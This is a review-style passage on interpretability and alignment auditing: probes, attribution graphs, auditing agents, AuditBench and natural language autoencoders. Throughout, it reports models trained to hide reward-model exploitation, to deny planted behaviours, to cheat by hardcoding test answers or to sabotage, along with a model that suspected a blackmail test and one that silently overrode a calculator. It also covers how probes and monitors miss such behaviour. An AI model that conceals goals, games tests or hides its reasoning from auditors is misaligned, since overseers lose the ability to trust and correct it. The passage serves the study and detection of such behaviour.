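Some recent studies use language models in place of human raters. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models rated 75 feature dashboards from 1 to 5 for how well the examples fitted a single theme. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74, but two raters can agree on a wrong theme. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which one model writes a description of a feature and another uses it to predict which texts activate the feature. Some of the texts that don't activate the feature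 activate a similar one, so a vague description should lead to mistakes. Researchers could give people the same prediction task to find out how often a convincing label misleads them.

### Probe scores in front of people

A probe score is much easier to read than a grid or a graph, but people can still misinterpret it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) displayed live probe readings beside a chatbot. The probes estimated what the model had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For each attribute, the dashboard showed a percentage for the most likely category and hid the others until the user clicked, to avoid overwhelming people. The 19 participants, mostly students or researchers, used the chatbot for tasks such as choosing an outfit or planning a trip.

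In tests on artificial conversations, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. With real users, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the readings about them were correct.

A probe is meant to show what the model has inferred, whether or not the inference is true. Checking whether its readings are true of the user is therefore a poor way to judge it, though this may be a reasonable way to judge a chatbot. One man saw that the dashboard had classified him as female, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The dashboard had apparently reported the model's inference correctly, although the inference was wrong. An auditor who dismissed the reading as an error would have missed the cause of the chatbot's behaviour.

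Participants could check a reading by changing it and asking for a new answer. When one set his socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot shortened his requested ten-day trip to eight days. This kind of test gives an auditor better evidence than the percentage alone and requires comparing only two answers.

The AUROC, the usual summary of a probe's accuracy, can also give people too much confidence in the probe. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe meant to detect when AI agents falsify information. This means that a random case of falsification gets a higher score than a random case without it about 98% of the time. But when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the cases of falsification. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 18.9%. A reviewer who knew only the AUROC might take the absence of an alarm as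 strong evidence of honesty.

Controlled experiments on how human reviewers use probe scores also seem to be missing. In at least one staged audit, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), raised probe scores misled human auditors into suspecting a harmless model.

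## Records of circuit tracing and model audits

Researchers who trace circuits and audit models have written about how they work, where they got stuck and what they got wrong. None of them tested an auditor's memory or varied how much an auditor had to remember, so these working records can suggest what slows people down but can't prove it.

### Reading an attribution graph step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a ten-token prompt. Software first generates the full graph. With the largest dictionary, about 235 features are active on each token, which gives 2,350 nodes. Arrows run only from earlier nodes to later ones, so there can be at most

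2,350 × 2,349 / 2 ≈ 2.8 million arrows

Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of arrows. The software then prunes the graph. If it keeps a tenth of the nodes, 235 in this case, there can be at most about 27,500 arrows (235 × 234 / 2). That is about 99% fewer than the maximum before pruning, but still far too many to read one at a time.

From here the work is largely manual. The researcher reads a feature's dashboard, checks which other features it connects to, and writes a label. Features that respond to a particular word or promote a particular next word are the easiest to label. Those in the middle of the model are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from a label suggested by software but generally found human labels more reliable. The researcher then groups features that do the same job on this prompt,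 proposes a path from the prompt to the output, and tests it by changing a group's activity in the original model.

The software stores most of the information at each step. The last column of the table is inferred from the task, since nobody has measured what researchers keep in mind.

| Step | What the software stores | What the researcher has to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | All active features and their arrows | The question to answer |
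| Prune | The most influential features and arrows | That weaker influences are missing |
| Label | Example texts, promoted tokens and finished labels | Possible meanings of one feature while reading its examples |
| Group | The members of each group | What the members share, and whether their differences matter |
| Form a hypothesis | The grouped diagram | The proposed path and any rival explanation |
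| Test | The change in each group and in the output | What each explanation predicted |

The interface also lets researchers return to nodes and paths they have already explored, but it can't store judgements they haven't made yet. Working memory therefore probably matters most when researchers group features or form a hypothesis, because they compare several features or explanations before writing anything down.

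Ameisen and colleagues used 36 + 59 to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit of a sum separately from its size. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph would suggest, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The test supports the existence of a separate path for the last digit, but it doesn't support a precise account of how that path works.

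These tests are also fairly lenient, because the researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. In a broader check on pairs of features, they switched off the earlier feature and measured the effect on the later one. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph.

An experienced circuit tracer takes about two hours on one prompt, according to a Neuronpedia podcast. For a graph with 55 nodes, that is more than two minutes per node, compared with the six seconds per new concept that Lage and colleagues measured. Both figures are rough, but most of the two hours must go to work other than taking in finished labels, such as reading example texts, comparing features and running tests.

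### Where circuit tracing goes wrong

Some mistakes in circuit tracing have little to do with memory. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition features by plotting each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A sum such as 27 + 18 tells the two apart, because it ends in 5 but neither number ends in 6 or 9. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse for features related to refusing requests, which come in dozens of gradations and can't be plotted in this way.

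The graph sometimes leaves out the key step. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model determined that 1945 was right. That step depends on attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens a model draws information from, and the method doesn't explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three "correct answer" features that play a crucial role, but they could only guess at the rest. They write that this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

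In another example, someone had scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the prompt.

The graph also shows only active features, although a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, a well-known person's name suppresses "can't answer" features. Researchers studied this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such comparisons probably do burden working memory, because the evidence is in the difference between two graphs.

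Grouping makes a graph easier to read, but the groups can be untidy. Ameisen and colleagues' group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The groups are also hard to reuse. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. A researcher can remember that models have features for saying "during", but has to find the relevant ones again for each prompt. This limits how much an experienced reader gains from chunking.

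### The auditing game

An auditor starts with less information than someone tracing a circuit, because the auditor doesn't know which behaviour to explain. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku acquired the objective of scoring well with its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Its developers first trained it on texts that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as for recipes with chocolate and against advice to see a doctor. They then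 taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

If a model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe, an auditor has to connect this with the model's other odd behaviors to find the cause. Making that connection may well take working memory. But teams can share notes and divide up the work, so a team's success doesn't show how much any one person's memory mattered.

People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so researchers have since used AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes the first attempt, in which an agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. According to a summary of this work, the agent won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled many investigations. The improvement suggests that different investigations found different clues.

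Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one that had never processed those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been useful mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data. When these researchers gave new agents an autoencoder trained on general text, it didn't reliably improve the agents' results. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

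Agents could also search the training data directly, and they did better when they had less of it. When they had only the texts from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. Agents given the data from all the stages mostly searched data from the later stages, apparently because they expected the problem to have started there.

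### Memory, search, time or tools

For circuit tracing, the clearest limit in the records is the quality of the tools. A reader can't recover information that the graph leaves out, however good their memory. For the auditing game, the clearest problem is knowing where to search, although the detailed evidence comes from agents and may not apply to the human teams. Time is a serious constraint in both. Spending two hours on one suspicious answer is reasonable, but at that rate 1,000 answers would take a full-time researcher about a year.

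The evidence about memory is less direct. Ameisen and colleagues describe managing "cognitive load" as a fundamental challenge of the field. They want features that can be understood one at a time, so that nobody has to think about all of them together. If this design works, it would explain why their account contains few obvious failures of memory. But researchers may also forget things without noticing, and so not report it. The records therefore neither establish nor rule out that memory is the bottleneck.

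### An agent repeats six published circuit analyses

If labelling and testing take most of the time, it makes sense to give them to software. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this work to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They chose six published analyses of circuits in older language models. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components, nearly all of them attention heads, which move information from one token to another. The agent received a list of the components and had to work out what each one did.

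The agent studied one component at a time. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. Each component took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool uses. Claude then used the agent's descriptions to group components with the same function.

A second AI model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched those of the human experts. The agent did fairly well but usually fell short of a perfect match. A simpler system did about as well, even though it ran no experiments of its own and had to answer in one pass from a fixed set of results.

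Haklay and colleagues doubt that agreement with experts is a good standard. In one circuit, experts had labeled an attention head a "previous-token head", one that draws information from the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The researchers then checked 150 other texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The experts' label may have been right for their own prompts, but it is misleading as a general description.

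An agent may also know the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one of the circuits without giving it any data, it listed the individual heads and their functions. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognising the circuit. To test how much the agent relied on the experiments, they mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, and then it fell sharply. The agent therefore used the experimental results, but it may also have used what it remembered.

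Haklay and colleagues propose another measure, which doesn't need a human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change can serve as a distance between the two heads. A standard formula then scores how well each head fits its group:

score = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the head's average distance from the other heads in its group, and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means a good fit, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group. Across the five circuits tested, the experts' groups averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent was furthest behind on the largest circuit, where it averaged −0.13 and the experts 0.17. On another circuit the two were almost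 equal. The score measures only the grouping, so a group could score well and still have the wrong label.

### Which tools help an agent find hidden behaviours

Auditing agents are less likely to know the answer in advance when researchers plant new behaviours. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess to them. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated a model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

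All the agents could chat with the model. The table shows how often they succeeded with chat alone and with one extra tool.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | The model continues a piece of raw text | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The model has to continue an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
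| Transcripts from another auditing program | The agent reads summaries of earlier tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

"Assisted" means that a helper model wrote many different inputs and the agent received all the results. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because agents often ignored them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

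Tools that read the model's internal activity had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped considerably on one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government and led the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the assisted tools succeeded in 15 runs each.

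In another case, the agent had the right evidence but did not use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one.

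### How an agent's limits differ from a person's

An agent can keep a long series of results in its context, the text it can draw on at any moment, so it still has the first result when it reaches the fifth. It can also work in parallel. One of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Too much material can still be a problem for an agent. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the raw autoencoder output in several stages because it was too long and noisy for their agent to use. Evidence can also narrow an agent's search. Agents that read summaries of earlier tests questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of the runs with summaries, the agents used their questions to test ideas taken from the summaries. A human auditor might make the same mistake, but a memory limit of a few items is unlikely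 to be the cause in an agent.

The person in charge still has to check the agent's work, because even a successful run in AuditBench leaves ten guesses and no indication of which is right. That person has to test the model for the suspected behaviour and read the original evidence, since a summary may already contain the agent's misreading. One set of summaries correctly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents took this for sycophancy. A report that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, since agents using the best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs.

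*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which one person, working with an automated agent, identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, which made them much easier to catch than a model that conceals its behaviour.

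### Explanations in sentences

Some newer tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences, which spares the reader the work of labelling and grouping features. The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 consists of two modified copies of a language model. The first turns the model's activity at one token into a few short paragraphs of English. The second tries to rebuild the original activity from the English text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

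share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 1 is perfect, and their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Reading the explanations can give an auditor useful hypotheses. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

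Natural language autoencoders also let agents in the auditing game identify the cause of the model's odd habits without access to its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The autoencoders' explanations sometimes described a habit as a known bias of reward models, but this depended on which layer the autoencoder read. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but never the reward model.

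It is less clear that the sentences reduce the reader's load. Each token has its own explanation, and many of the claims are false. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's general theme were right, compared with 24% of those about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and checking the rest against the original text. A reader who follows this advice has to compare several explanations, and must either remember them or take notes.

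Reading only some of the explanations reduces the work but can miss things. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and had an AI grader read the explanations. In one test, where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, it openly wrote that it suspected a test more often than the grader found this suspicion in the sampled explanations. The remark took up only a small part of an answer thousands of tokens long, so the sample could easily miss it.

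Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the more basic objection that a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activity, but not that the text is right about what the activity does. In their example, an explanation contains two claims, that the activity responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first claim to rebuild the activity. The claim about softening bad news, which is the one an auditor cares about, could then be false without lowering the score.

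An experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, supports this objection. Before the main training, the first copy learns to write explanations by imitating Claude's guesses about what the model might be thinking. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), researchers told Claude to make these guesses false. After training, the autoencoder scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that had started from normal guesses. But an AI judge rated only 0.7% of its claims about the text as true, versus 7.6% for the normal one. Both usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for most of the reconstruction. The normal autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, so the result may not hold for larger models.

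Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstruction score, but also tested whether editing an explanation would change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the explanation mentioned "rabbit". They edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, had the second copy turn both versions into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence, but point out that it comes from the change in the model's behaviour and not from the score.

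Such checks are harder for the beliefs and motives that auditors most want to know about. Explanations mentioned testing less often when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. This suggests that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. As Šekrst and Geld argue, it could be a belief about being tested or a response to artificial wording.

One proposed format for explanations would show what identifies the activity separately from what it supposedly does, and mark the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. It would also show the error rate for checkable claims beside the explanation. Auditors would have a little more to read, but they would no longer need to remember which sentences nobody has checked.

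For now, auditors can use the written explanations to decide what to look for with a more detailed tool. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then drew an attribution graph, which showed that features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. The graph also showed that these features influenced the model's answer more than the calculator's result did.
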